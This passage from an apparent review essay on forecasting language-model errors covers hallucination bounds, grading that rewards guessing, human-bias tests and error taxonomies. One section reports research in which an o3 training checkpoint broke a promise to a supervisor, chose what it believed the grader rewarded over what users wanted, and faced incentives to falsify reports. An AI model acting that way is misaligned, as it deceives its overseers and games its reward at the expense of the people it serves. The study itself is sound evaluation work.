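This makes it possible to predict errors from anything known to make the judging task hard. Sometimes the model's design makes it hard. An old trigram model chooses each word using only the previous two, so it cannot use a "she" or "he" from earlier in the sentence to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of". If both versions are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on. With birthdays, the task is hard because there is no pattern to learn.

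### A worked example with 10,000 birthdays

Suppose a training text contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. Those 2,000 are 20 percent of the statements, so a base model should get about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

The denominator of the once-seen share is the number of statements, not the number of people. If the text instead covered 10,000 people, with 2,000 birthdays appearing once and 8,000 appearing five times each, there would be 42,000 statements and the once-seen share would be only 4.8 percent.

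The formal result of Kalai and colleagues also subtracts a margin for chance. With at least 99 percent probability,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *s* is the once-seen share, *N* is the number of statements and *E* is the number of wrong dates for each person, here 364. The table keeps *s* at 20 percent and assumes perfect calibration, so δ = 0.

| Birthday statements, *N* | Subtracted for wrong dates | Subtracted for chance | Guaranteed minimum error rate |
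|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 90.3 points | None |
| 1 million | 0.5 points | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.5 points | 1.5 points | 18.0% |

The theorem therefore guarantees no minimum error rate for the original 10,000 statements, though 20 percent may still be a good estimate, since proofs of this kind tend to use generous margins. The earlier bound from Kalai and Vempala doesn't guarantee a minimum either, because it subtracts 300 times the ratio of true to false possibilities. For birthdays, that is 300/364, or 82 percentage points, at any sample size.

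The estimate also depends on several assumptions:

- The training text contains no false birthdays, and each birthday is written in only one way.
- Birthdays are random and independent, so one person's gives no clue to another's.
- Users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them. If they ask about obscure people more often, the error rate will be higher.
- The model is a calibrated base model, without post-training or access to a search engine.

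The 2,000 birthdays that appeared once are used only to estimate how often a future question will concern someone the model has never read about. The argument does not identify which birthdays the model will get wrong. The model could get all 2,000 right by memorising every birthday in the text.

### How far the bound applies to real models

Applying the bound to a model requires counting the facts in its training text, where the same fact can be worded in many ways. Developers also remove duplicate documents before training, which can turn a repeated fact into one that appears only once. The count would miss common misconceptions, which are false statements that appear many times.

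*Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's framework defines a fact as a statement that belongs to the body of text from which the training documents come. A model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a correct one. The bound therefore measures errors only to the extent that the source text is accurate and complete.

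The most important limit is that people mostly use models after post-training. Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that hallucinations are inevitable. A program could answer some questions using a database and a calculator, respond "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. The bound allows for this because such a program would be a badly calibrated predictor of text, which makes δ large. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training that rewards good answers.

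Search tools also change the forecast, because the error rate of a model that can look up a birthday depends less on how often that birthday appeared in training and more on whether the search finds the right page. Search reduces hallucinations in practice, but it may not help with miscalculations or with answers that contradict the user's own text. When a search finds nothing useful, the model must still either guess or answer "I don't know."

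### Why grading can reward guessing

That choice depends partly on how developers score answers. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure, and developers who choose the higher-scoring model will get more errors stated with confidence.

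They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 75 percent, a mistake costs 3 points. A model with probability *c* of being right can then expect

*c* − 3(1 − *c*) = 4*c* − 3

points from answering, which is positive only if *c* is above 0.75. Some exams for people have used similar penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

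The arithmetic shows that right-or-wrong grading favours guessing, but it does not measure how much of any model's behaviour comes from benchmarks. Developers can also use other rewards in training. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, describes a method that rewards a model for answering as many questions as it can while keeping its error rate below a set limit. The full method let a model answer 42.4 percent of maths questions at an error rate of 5 percent. Removing the reward for the number of questions answered hurt results the most, while removing a separate reward for accurate statements of confidence did little or no harm.

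A model trained to abstain can lack knowledge without giving false answers. Two models with the same gaps in knowledge could have very different error rates if one declines to answer where the other guesses. To forecast errors after deployment, we need to know how the developers rewarded abstention as well as what data they trained the model on.

### Models that side with their grader

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to aim for whatever it believes the grader rewards, even if its users or developers want something else. This is hard to detect when the grader rewards the intended behaviour, because both aims then lead to the same answer. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two as follows:

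1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one behaviour and another authority prefers the opposite. The other authority might be users or OpenAI's leadership.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how much their behaviour differed.

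Stating the grader's preference in the prompt could have made the model suspect a test. The opposing authority was necessary because a model told only that graders like a coding style might adopt it, assuming that users like it too.

The researchers applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but could then finish the work only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

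| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports, showed a similar change. The model's choices on neutral matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, also matched the grader's preferences more often as training went on. This trend was clear on average over 14 sets of tasks but mixed on two of the four main sets.

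To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please a known authority. The method mostly identified the right authority, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The method also detected a large shift in a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The grader's supposed preference affected that version's coding style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, cheating raised the effect only from 2 to 15 points.

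The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (LessWrong user vigji, 2026) compared the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and could not reproduce the effect. Either this kind of training does not always make models side with the grader, or the method does not always detect when it does.

A model that breaks a promise does not lack the relevant knowledge, so it is not confabulating. But the experiment suggests a way to predict the direction of some errors. If a model believes that graders prefer a complete answer to an admission of ignorance, its errors should tend to be answers that falsely appear complete. Højmark and colleagues tested coding style, promise-keeping and falsifying reports, so we don't yet know whether this extends to factual questions.

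### Which habits spread during training

Training can also spread a habit it doesn't directly reward, if the habit tends to accompany something it does reward. Suppose half of a model's answers sound confident, and 60 percent of the confident answers are correct, compared with 40 percent of the others. The grader rewards only correctness. If each round of training made answers more common in proportion to their average reward, the confident share would rise from 50 to 60 percent after one round and to 69 percent after two. If the model then also sounded confident on questions it could not answer, it would make confident mistakes.

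Biologists describe this kind of change with the Price equation. In simplified form,

change in average trait = covariance of trait and relative reward + other changes

where covariance measures how far the two rise and fall together, and relative reward is the reward divided by the average. In the example, the covariance is 0.10, which matches the first increase of 10 percentage points.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning. One experiment used a simple artificial system with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. The researchers gave the responses a trait that was correlated with their quality but did not affect the reward. As predicted, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

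The Price equation accounts for a change using a given correlation, so it can forecast further change only if that correlation persists. In the example, confident answers might stop being more accurate once the model answered every question confidently, and the habit would then stop spreading. To predict the habit's final frequency, researchers would need to know how the correlation changes during training.

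Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures how much different training pressures contribute to the spread of a trait. One prediction is that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Working out what the grader rewards can help a model in almost any environment, unlike a trick that only passes one kind of coding test.

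*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy mathematical model. Even if reward-seeking is very rare at the start, enough variety in the training can make it dominant. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates that the starting point still matters, because of "rich-get-richer" effects. Training can reward a behaviour only when the model produces it, so behaviours that are already common have an advantage that a forecast based only on the reward would miss.

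### Occurrence, direction and content

The arguments from training differ in what they predict about an error.

| Argument | Occurrence | Direction | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable text is easier | Which cases are harder, but not the error rate | Towards more common text | Occasionally, as with 30 in place of 29 |
| Once-seen facts | A minimum rate for a category, for a calibrated base model | No | No |
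| Right-or-wrong grading | More wrong answers where the model is unsure, but not how many | Towards guessing and away from admitting doubt | No |
| Siding with the grader | More likely where the grader and users want different things | Towards what the model believes the grader rewards | Only if the options are few and known |
| Spread of traits | No, unless the trait is itself an error | Whether a trait becomes more or less common | No |

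Only the once-seen argument gives an error rate, and post-training can move a model's actual rate far from it. The other arguments are more useful for choosing what to test, such as rare versions of familiar tasks or questions where an honest answer would score badly.

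## Do tests built for human biases predict model errors?

Psychology experiments have produced a long list of human biases and a test for each, which gives researchers another way to choose what to test in language models. Since 2022, they have given many of these tests to models. Some tests predicted exactly what a model would get wrong. Others showed no bias, or a bias opposite to the human one, and several findings from one model did not hold for another.

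### Human biases as hypotheses about code

Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, used four human biases to guess how Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, would fail. For each bias, they changed programming tasks in a way that should trigger the suspected error, measured how far accuracy fell, and checked whether Codex's programs contained that error. The last check was needed because the change could have lowered accuracy for other reasons.

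| Human bias | Change to the task | Accuracy | Predicted fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | An unrelated, unfinished function comes first | From 33% to 2–11% | 81% of programs repeated that function's last line |
| Anchoring | A similar but faulty function comes first | Fell | 32–61% of programs reused its loop when the prompt also gave part of the solution |
| Availability | Operations come in an unusual order, such as squaring a sum | From 50% to 17% | 75% of the wrong programs used the usual order |
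| Attribute substitution | The function must have a misleading name | From 100% to 4–5% | 52–80% of programs did what the name suggested |

Jones and Steinhardt then used attribute substitution to look for a more dangerous error. If Codex replaces a hard condition with an easier one, it should struggle with an instruction to delete only files that use every software package on a list. With one or two packages on the list, it wrote a correct program 90 percent of the time. With three or more, it responded to at least 80 percent of the requests with a program that would delete the wrong files, such as any file that used just one of the packages.

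This is a success for the method, but it doesn't show that Codex shares a mechanism with people. The human framing effect is a change in preference when the same outcome is presented as a gain or a loss, whereas Codex copied a line from an unrelated function. A simpler explanation is that it was continuing a pattern, since a program with one unfinished function often contains another. Jones and Steinhardt themselves treat people only as a "reference system", a source of ideas about how models might fail, and warn that models may also fail in ways that no known system does.

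### When the puzzle is in the training data

Many classic tests are famous, so a model's training data may include both the questions and the usual human answers. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, tested GPT-3 on 12 well-known problems. It answered six correctly and made a typical human mistake on the other six, including the Linda problem.

Small changes to the problems led GPT-3 to make mistakes that people would be unlikely to make. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, although the right answer is 5. Binz and Schulz changed the text to say that the bat cost $1 more than *the bat*, which is impossible, and GPT-3 still answered 10 cents. They concluded that such puzzles could not show whether GPT-3 was reasoning or repeating what it had read. On choices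 between gambles, where memory was less likely to help, GPT-3 showed three of six biases that Kahneman and Tversky had found in people.

*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) used 200 newly written puzzles. One asks for the price of a camera if a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The right answer is 20 cents, though 40 cents is tempting. The table shows results for the 150 math puzzles of this kind.

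| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

The smallest models gave the tempting answer less than 5 percent of the time because they mostly failed to understand the question. The human error appeared as models improved, peaked above the human rate and then largely vanished. From GPT-3 to ChatGPT-3.5, the test became worse at predicting both whether a model would make a mistake and what the mistake would be. The tempting answer made up 84 percent of GPT-3's wrong answers but only 37 percent of ChatGPT-3.5's.

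Written-out reasoning explains part of the change. When Hagendorff and colleagues told GPT-3 to use algebra, its tempting wrong answers fell from 80 to 29 percent. Correct answers rose only to 28 percent, while other mistakes rose from 15 to 43 percent. The instruction mostly replaced a predictable error with less predictable ones. ChatGPT-4 still got 88 percent right when told to answer without explaining.

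A model that solves reworded puzzles may have learned from similar ones in training. GPT-3's accuracy on one type, about things that double every day, rose from 12 to 92 percent after it saw seven solved examples. Rewording puzzles is therefore only a partial defence against contamination, because the new puzzles had the same structure as the old ones. Contamination can distort results in either direction. A model may repeat a human mistake it has read about, or it may pass the test because it has read many solutions and still make the same kind of mistake on a less familiar problem.

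Hagendorff and colleagues find this explanation less likely for the other 50 puzzles, which were too varied to share a solution. Each asked a question with a false assumption, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills. GPT-3 accepted the assumption 72 percent of the time, even though it had the knowledge to reject it. ChatGPT-4 answered correctly 88 percent of the time.

### Anchoring under one name

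Results on anchoring conflicted from the start. Jones and Steinhardt gave GPT-3 numerical questions with an anchor 50 percent above or below the true answer. The model's estimate moved towards the anchor in 43 percent of cases and away in 11 percent, though another 32 percent of the answers were gibberish. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) found several other human effects in GPT-3 but no anchoring.

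In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) looked for smaller shifts in six small open models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. Each prompt mentioned a roulette wheel that had landed on a low or high number, then asked for a percentage, such as the share of United Nations members that are Asian countries. Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability *p*ᵢ of every answer *i* from 0 to 100 percent and took the weighted average, Σ*i* *p*ᵢ, rather than sampling answers.

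The average of a model's possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, can shift even when the most likely answer stays the same. Suppose that after a low number, a model gives the answer 30 percent a probability of 0.6 and the answer 50 percent a probability of 0.4. The average is 38 percent. If a high number changes the probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45, the average rises to 39 percent, but the most likely answer is still 30 percent.

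Higher anchors mostly raised the average estimate, by amounts that varied widely between models. Valencia-Clavijo used the classic question about African countries only as a check and left it out of the totals because the models might have seen it in training. Valencia-Clavijo also removed parts of the prompt in every possible combination to measure how much the anchor contributed to each answer's probability. That contribution did not always rise when the estimates did. Valencia-Clavijo does not claim that the models share the mechanism behind human anchoring.

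There are several ways a number in the question could affect a model's answer. The model might copy it, or treat it as a hint, which is often reasonable because people who mention a number usually have a reason. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, separates a hint from an irrelevant number by presenting the same figure as either the output of a random-number generator or the word of a reliable source. For each, Jhang calculates

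anchoring index = ln(estimate after high anchor / estimate after low anchor) / ln(high anchor / low anchor)

The anchoring index is 0 if the anchors have no effect and 1 if the estimates differ by as much as the anchors do. Suppose a river is 2,000 miles long and the anchors are 3,000 and 1,333. Estimates of 2,200 and 1,900 would give an index of about 0.18. A high index would be a clear error if the anchors were random numbers, but it might reflect sensible trust if they came from a reliable source.

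### A preference for "no"

Moral dilemmas often have no agreed right answer, but a model makes an error if it changes its advice when someone merely rewords the question, whichever answer is right. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) used this kind of inconsistency to compare people with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The first study gave 22 dilemmas to the models and to 285 people in the United States.

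People tend to prefer harm caused by inaction to harm caused by action, which psychologists call omission bias. The models showed a stronger version of this bias. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time when it meant carrying on as before. The human bias correctly predicted the direction of the models' errors, but not their size.

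The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased. In everyday dilemmas based on Reddit posts, the gap between opposite phrasings was 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models. People tend to agree with whatever they are asked in questionnaires, so one would expect models to lean towards "yes". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested that prediction directly and found that models leaned towards "no" even when "no" meant agreement.

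*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) shows that this apparent bias has several causes. The study ran 1.35 million trials on ten more recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with different reasoning settings. A consistent model that says "yes" when asked whether it approves of an action should say "no" when asked whether it opposes that action. An inconsistent model might favour the word "no", the option printed last or the act of rejecting a proposal.

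To separate the first two, Huang reversed the order of the printed options. Let *d* be how much more often a model supports a course of action when "yes" expresses support than when "no" does. It is 0 for a consistent model and −1 for one that always says "no". If *d*₁ is the value with "yes" printed first and *d*₂ the value with "no" first, then

word effect = ½(*d*₁ + *d*₂)
position effect = ½(*d*₁ − *d*₂)

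Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a *d*₁ of −0.91, the sum of a word effect of −0.70 and a position effect of −0.21, which imply a *d*₂ of −0.49. The pulls towards "no" and towards the last option add together when "yes" comes first and partly cancel when "no" comes first.

Neutral labels such as A and B were needed to separate a preference for the word "yes" or "no" from a preference for affirming or rejecting. With these labels, Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no preference for affirming or rejecting. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning showed the reverse pattern. Its yes–no contrast was only −0.08, but with neutral labels its preference for affirming what the question proposed was +0.42. An ordinary test with reversed questions would have rated Luna among the most consistent models and missed its largest bias.

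Every model and setting that Huang tested had at least one such effect, but the direction could differ. In yes–no questions, the Google models favoured the first option, while the Claude models with a sizeable position effect favoured the last. The order of options also affects people's survey answers, but the human evidence would not have predicted these differences between models. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral judgements, and concluded that earlier findings about those judgements did not hold up.

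The answer format causes some of these errors. Huang also let models state their decisions in their own words and had another model record which side they had taken. Of these answers, 97.5 percent took a clear side, and recording models from two companies agreed on 99.3 percent of them. Someone using a model to make decisions could therefore avoid some of these errors by not asking for a yes or no.

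### Pretraining or fine-tuning

If biases come from pretraining, forecasters could test a base model and expect similar biases in every assistant built from it. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes evidence against this from Cheung and colleagues, who compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version strongly favoured inaction and answering "no", but neither the base model nor a version trained on data from psychology experiments did.

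Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own set of instructions and on the other's, three times per combination. They then measured 32 biases in every resulting model. Most of the tests came from a collection of 30,000 in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024). Each test in the collection compares a model's answers with and without something expected to trigger a bias.

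The pattern of biases depended more on the base model than on the instructions. Itzhak and colleagues measured this with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the members of each group resemble one another more than they resemble the other group. The score was 0.10 when they grouped models by base model, 0.03 when they grouped them by instructions, and 0.01 for random groups. Grouping by base model also worked better for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained. But 0.10 is a low score, so the base model leaves much of the pattern unexplained.

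Cheung and colleagues asked whether a bias appears before fine-tuning, while Itzhak and colleagues asked which fine-tuned models resemble each other. Their results could both hold if fine-tuning brings out tendencies that differ between base models. On one measure of belief bias, in which people judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion, the T5 and OLMo base models both scored near zero. After their original fine-tuning, T5 scored 0.50 in the same direction as people, and OLMo scored 0.32 in the opposite direction.

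Knowing the base model and the fine-tuning instructions still left a lot of uncertainty about a model's biases. When Itzhak and colleagues averaged the biases of their three retrained versions, the correlation with the original fine-tuned model was 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The averages accounted for about a quarter to a third of the differences between biases. The mismatch is not due to chance alone, because the retraining used a method that needs less compute and, for T5's instructions, less data.

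### Trying to remove the biases

A correct account of what causes a bias should suggest how to reduce it. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GPT-4o-mini and two open models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, with four families of bias. On opinion questions, all three models picked the first option 77 to 79 percent of the time, against 37 percent expected by chance. Instructions designed to counter bias greatly reduced this preference, but for judgement biases such as anchoring, they lowered accuracy by 4.4 percentage points.

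They also looked for the biases inside the two open models. A simple classifier could predict from a model's internal activity, with 97.8 percent accuracy, whether the prompt encouraged or discouraged a bias. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because one version of the prompt said that similar past cases "often provide reliable indicators" and the other said that they do not. The classifier may have detected that difference in instructions instead of a biased judgement.

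Changing a model's internal activity is a better test. When Huang, Zhang and colleagues shifted this activity away from the direction associated with bias, biased answers fell by 26 to 32 percent. Llama's other abilities barely declined, but Qwen lost up to 19 percentage points on other tests when the team targeted its judgement biases. The internal patterns in the two models were almost unrelated, but that alone doesn't prove the mechanisms differ, because separately trained models can represent the same thing in different coordinates.

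Jhang tested whether models make smaller errors when they produce several estimates and average them, which sometimes helps people. The estimates were not independent, because the model wrote them all in one answer and had the earlier ones in its context. The study covered anchoring, hindsight, base rates, the Linda error and preference for the status quo, and many of the questions were newly written. The models included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Before collecting the main data, Jhang published a list of 45 tests, each predicting the direction of an effect in a particular model. Eleven came out as predicted. Only one effect was larger than the minimum Jhang had decided would matter, and it was an increase in error, in which gpt-oss-120b became less certain of events it had just been told had happened.

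In a later experiment in the same study, asking a model to attach a weight to each estimate raised its error on probability problems by 2.75 percentage points and widened the gap between its answers to differently framed versions of a question by 3.88 points. Using the weights to average the estimates changed the errors by less than 0.07 points, so the request itself caused the harm. Asking the model to work through the arithmetic in short steps brought its errors on probability problems close to the minimum.

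### Whether the cause matters

Defenders of these tests can argue that a hypothesis borrowed from human psychology only has to predict errors, whatever causes them. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, use the term "cognitive bias" for models in roughly this way, without assuming that a model thinks. They compare some hallucinations with false memories. People who study a list of words such as "bed", "rest" and "dream" often remember seeing the unlisted word "sleep". If the comparison is right, the details a model invents should be those most closely associated with the true ones. Researchers could test this by measuring the associations first.

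The reply is sound for the conditions a test has already covered, but the cause matters when extending the prediction to new conditions or fixing the error. If Codex copied unfinished functions because it was continuing a pattern, we should expect more copying wherever text repeats, but we would have no reason to expect it to react to gains and losses. Reversing the printed options would cancel Sonnet 4.5's position bias on average but would not change Luna's preference for affirming.

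Human biases also often fail to predict the direction of a model's error. Models leaned towards "no" where people lean towards agreement. According to Jhang's review of earlier work, the models that Malberg and colleagues tested preferred change on average, while another set of experiments found a preference for the status quo, as in people. Malberg and colleagues found each of the 30 biases they tested for in at least some of 20 models, so the list of human biases is a good source of errors to test for, but a hospital can't use it to predict which ones to expect in the model it is about to buy.

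The method has worked best on new cases when researchers wrote down a specific wrong answer and tested the exact model they were interested in. Like the experiments on people, these studies did not measure how often questions that trigger a bias come up in ordinary use.

Huang's results suggest a more general predictor that does not depend on a human label. The study separately used ratings, instead of yes–no questions, to measure how strongly each model favoured one side of a dilemma. Changes in wording had little effect where the model strongly favoured one side and a large effect where it was close to indifferent. For a model known to be sensitive to wording, ratings collected in advance could therefore show which of its decisions a rephrased question is most likely to reverse.

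## Does sorting errors into types help to predict new ones?

Researchers can also start from a model's own errors instead of from human biases. They sort the errors into types and look for the same types elsewhere. These types help more with prediction when they describe questions, because anyone can compare a new question with them before the model answers it, whereas types that describe what is wrong with an answer apply only once the answer exists.

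### Inputs that a system wrongly treats as the same

Jones and Steinhardt, who had used human biases to find errors in Codex, later helped to build MultiMon, a program that searches for failures without a theory of them. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) describes MultiMon and its use on image generators.

Many generators at the time relied on CLIP, a model that turns a written description into a list of numbers called an embedding. The generator worked from the embedding, so if two descriptions with different meanings had nearly the same one, it would draw much the same picture for both. At least one picture would then be wrong. MultiMon uses this to find failures without drawing anything:

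1. **Collect pairs.** The program compares every pair of sentences in a large collection, such as captions for photographs. It keeps the 150 pairs with the most similar CLIP embeddings, leaving out any that a second text model also rates as similar. "A table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups" would be a typical pair.
2. **Describe the patterns.** A language model such as GPT-4 reads the pairs and lists general types of failure, such as ignoring negation or words like "few" and "many".
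3. **Generate new pairs.** A language model receives one of these descriptions and writes new pairs that should cause the same failure.

The third step turns each description into a prediction that researchers can test. GPT-4 found 14 types of failure, and for 12 of them at least half of the new pairs had embeddings similar enough to make a wrong picture likely. Tong and colleagues then ran 100 new pairs through image generators and judged the pictures without knowing which pairs came from MultiMon. At least one picture was wrong for 80 percent of MultiMon's pairs, compared with 20 percent of the pairs that GPT-4 wrote from patterns it found in randomly chosen captions.

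When Tong and colleagues withheld the collected pairs, GPT-4 named only 2 of the 14 types, and its descriptions produced likely failures just 29 percent of the time. It therefore probably didn't find most of the types by drawing on accounts of CLIP's weaknesses in its training data.

The researchers could also direct the program towards a particular use. When they asked for examples relevant to self-driving cars, 75 percent of the new pairs were likely failures. In one pair, the first description was of an autonomous vehicle approaching a stop sign, and the second was of an autonomous vehicle ignoring one.

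Some of the failures carried over to generators that do not use CLIP. About 70 percent of 27 prompts failed on DeepFloyd, and a similar share failed on DALL-E 3, which OpenAI released after the prompts were public. The DALL-E 3 result is a real forecast about a new system, but an easy one, because the prompts came from the paper's illustrations, which Tong and colleagues had picked because they had already produced wrong pictures elsewhere.

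MultiMon works well on image generators because comparing embeddings takes little compute. Applying it to language models would require an efficient way to find questions that get the same answer but shouldn't. As with the tests built for human biases, MultiMon's success rates do not measure how often ordinary users' prompts fail.

### A map of wrong answers

Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, start from wrong answers. Their method, ErrorMap, uses a language model as the analyst:

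1. For each wrong answer, the analyst also sees the question, the reference answer if there is one, and correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct solution needs and checks the wrong answer against the list.
2. The analyst finds the first major error and gives it a short label. Later errors often follow from the first, so they receive no label of their own.
3. A language model groups the labels into categories, revising its list as it reads more of them.
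4. The model assigns every error to a category. Repeating the last two steps within a category produces subtypes.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues applied this to 83 models and 35 datasets. They sampled about a tenth of the failures, roughly 7,000, and obtained a taxonomy of 17 categories called ErrorAtlas. The most common category is faulty logical reasoning, followed by leaving out something the question required, and then miscalculation.

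The categories help to explain test scores. About 44 percent of the errors on three difficult benchmarks had little to do with reasoning, although two of the benchmarks mainly test reasoning. These errors were often miscalculations, miscounts or omissions. Sorting the errors also showed that Gemini 1.5 Pro outperformed the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash largely by making fewer computation errors and giving fewer incomplete arguments. A buyer could use that to decide whether the more expensive model is worth the price.

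The taxonomy covered 95.2 percent of the sampled errors. To check the assignments, a second language model compared each error's assigned category with a random one, and it chose the assigned category 92 percent of the time. This test is easy, because guessing would score 50 percent and the random category will often be obviously wrong. ErrorMap's breakdown of GPT-4o's errors on one benchmark also resembled the one that the benchmark's makers had produced by hand, which is better evidence. These checks don't measure whether the categories predict errors on new questions.

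For confabulation, the categories are also too broad. "Factual error" covers any inaccurate or invented fact, so it would include giving a random birthday for a stranger, saying that a French actor with an Italian-sounding name has Italian as his mother tongue, and repeating a popular misconception. These errors arise in different ways and on different questions.

### Failures of agent teams

Cemri and colleagues (2025) built a taxonomy of failures by hand for systems in which several language-model agents work together. Six experts studied seven such systems on more than 200 tasks and refined the categories by repeatedly checking whether they agreed with each other. The taxonomy, called MAST, has 14 failure modes in three groups: poor task specification, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result.

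The raters' agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. This statistic corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agreed on 90 percent of cases and would have agreed on 20 percent by chance, kappa would be 0.70/0.80, or about 0.88. A value this high means that trained people can apply the labels consistently. But raters can agree perfectly about why a run failed after reading its record, so their agreement doesn't show that the labels predict anything.

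*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to both successful and failed runs. The largest difference was in incorrect verification, where an agent approves a faulty result. With Gemini 3 Flash, it occurred in 66 percent of failed runs and 14 percent of successful ones. With gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 94 and 50 percent. If half of all runs fail, a Gemini run with this problem would fail 82.5 percent of the time (66/(66 + 14)), and a gpt-oss run would fail 65 percent of the time. The paper calls verification failures strongly predictive of task failure, but they become visible only during the run. They could therefore help a monitor stop a run that is going wrong, but they can't be used to forecast failure before the run starts.

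### Symptoms, causes and triggers

Categories such as "calculation error" or "incorrect verification" describe symptoms. A forecast needs a trigger that someone can recognise before the model answers. It also helps to know the cause, because the same symptom can have several causes with different triggers. A miscount, for instance, might arise in any of these ways:

| Possible cause | When to expect the error | Likely wrong answer |
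|---|---|---|
| The model gives the usual number for a familiar subject | A familiar animal or logo has an unusual detail | The usual number, such as four legs |
| The model favours numbers that are common in writing | The right number is rarely written | A common number nearby, such as 30 for 29 |
| The model loses track during a long count | The list is long | Too high or too low, varying between samples |

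All three would go into the same ErrorAtlas category, "counting/enumeration error". Someone who knew only that a model often miscounts could not tell whether to expect errors on altered logos or on long lists, or whether drawing more samples would help.

Sorting errors by symptom supports a limited forecast. If 12 percent of a model's errors were miscalculations last month, and next month's questions are of the same kind, the share will probably be similar. But the figure doesn't help predict whether the model will fail on a particular question, and it may be badly wrong if the kind of question changes.

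As with human biases, a trigger such as "ignores negation" can be useful even if nobody knows the cause. Knowing the cause matters mainly for judging how far the pattern extends. Many of the prompts that failed on generators using CLIP also failed on generators with a different text model, which suggests that the fault is not only in CLIP. Tong and colleagues suspect that the text models' training data share some gaps.

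Researchers have also begun to look for what triggers failures in teams of agents. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) builds a taxonomy from 3,211 failed runs in fields such as medicine, finance and coding. Many failures appeared only after the agents had seen one another's answers. Researchers could test this trigger by hiding the answers for another round and checking whether the failures become rarer.

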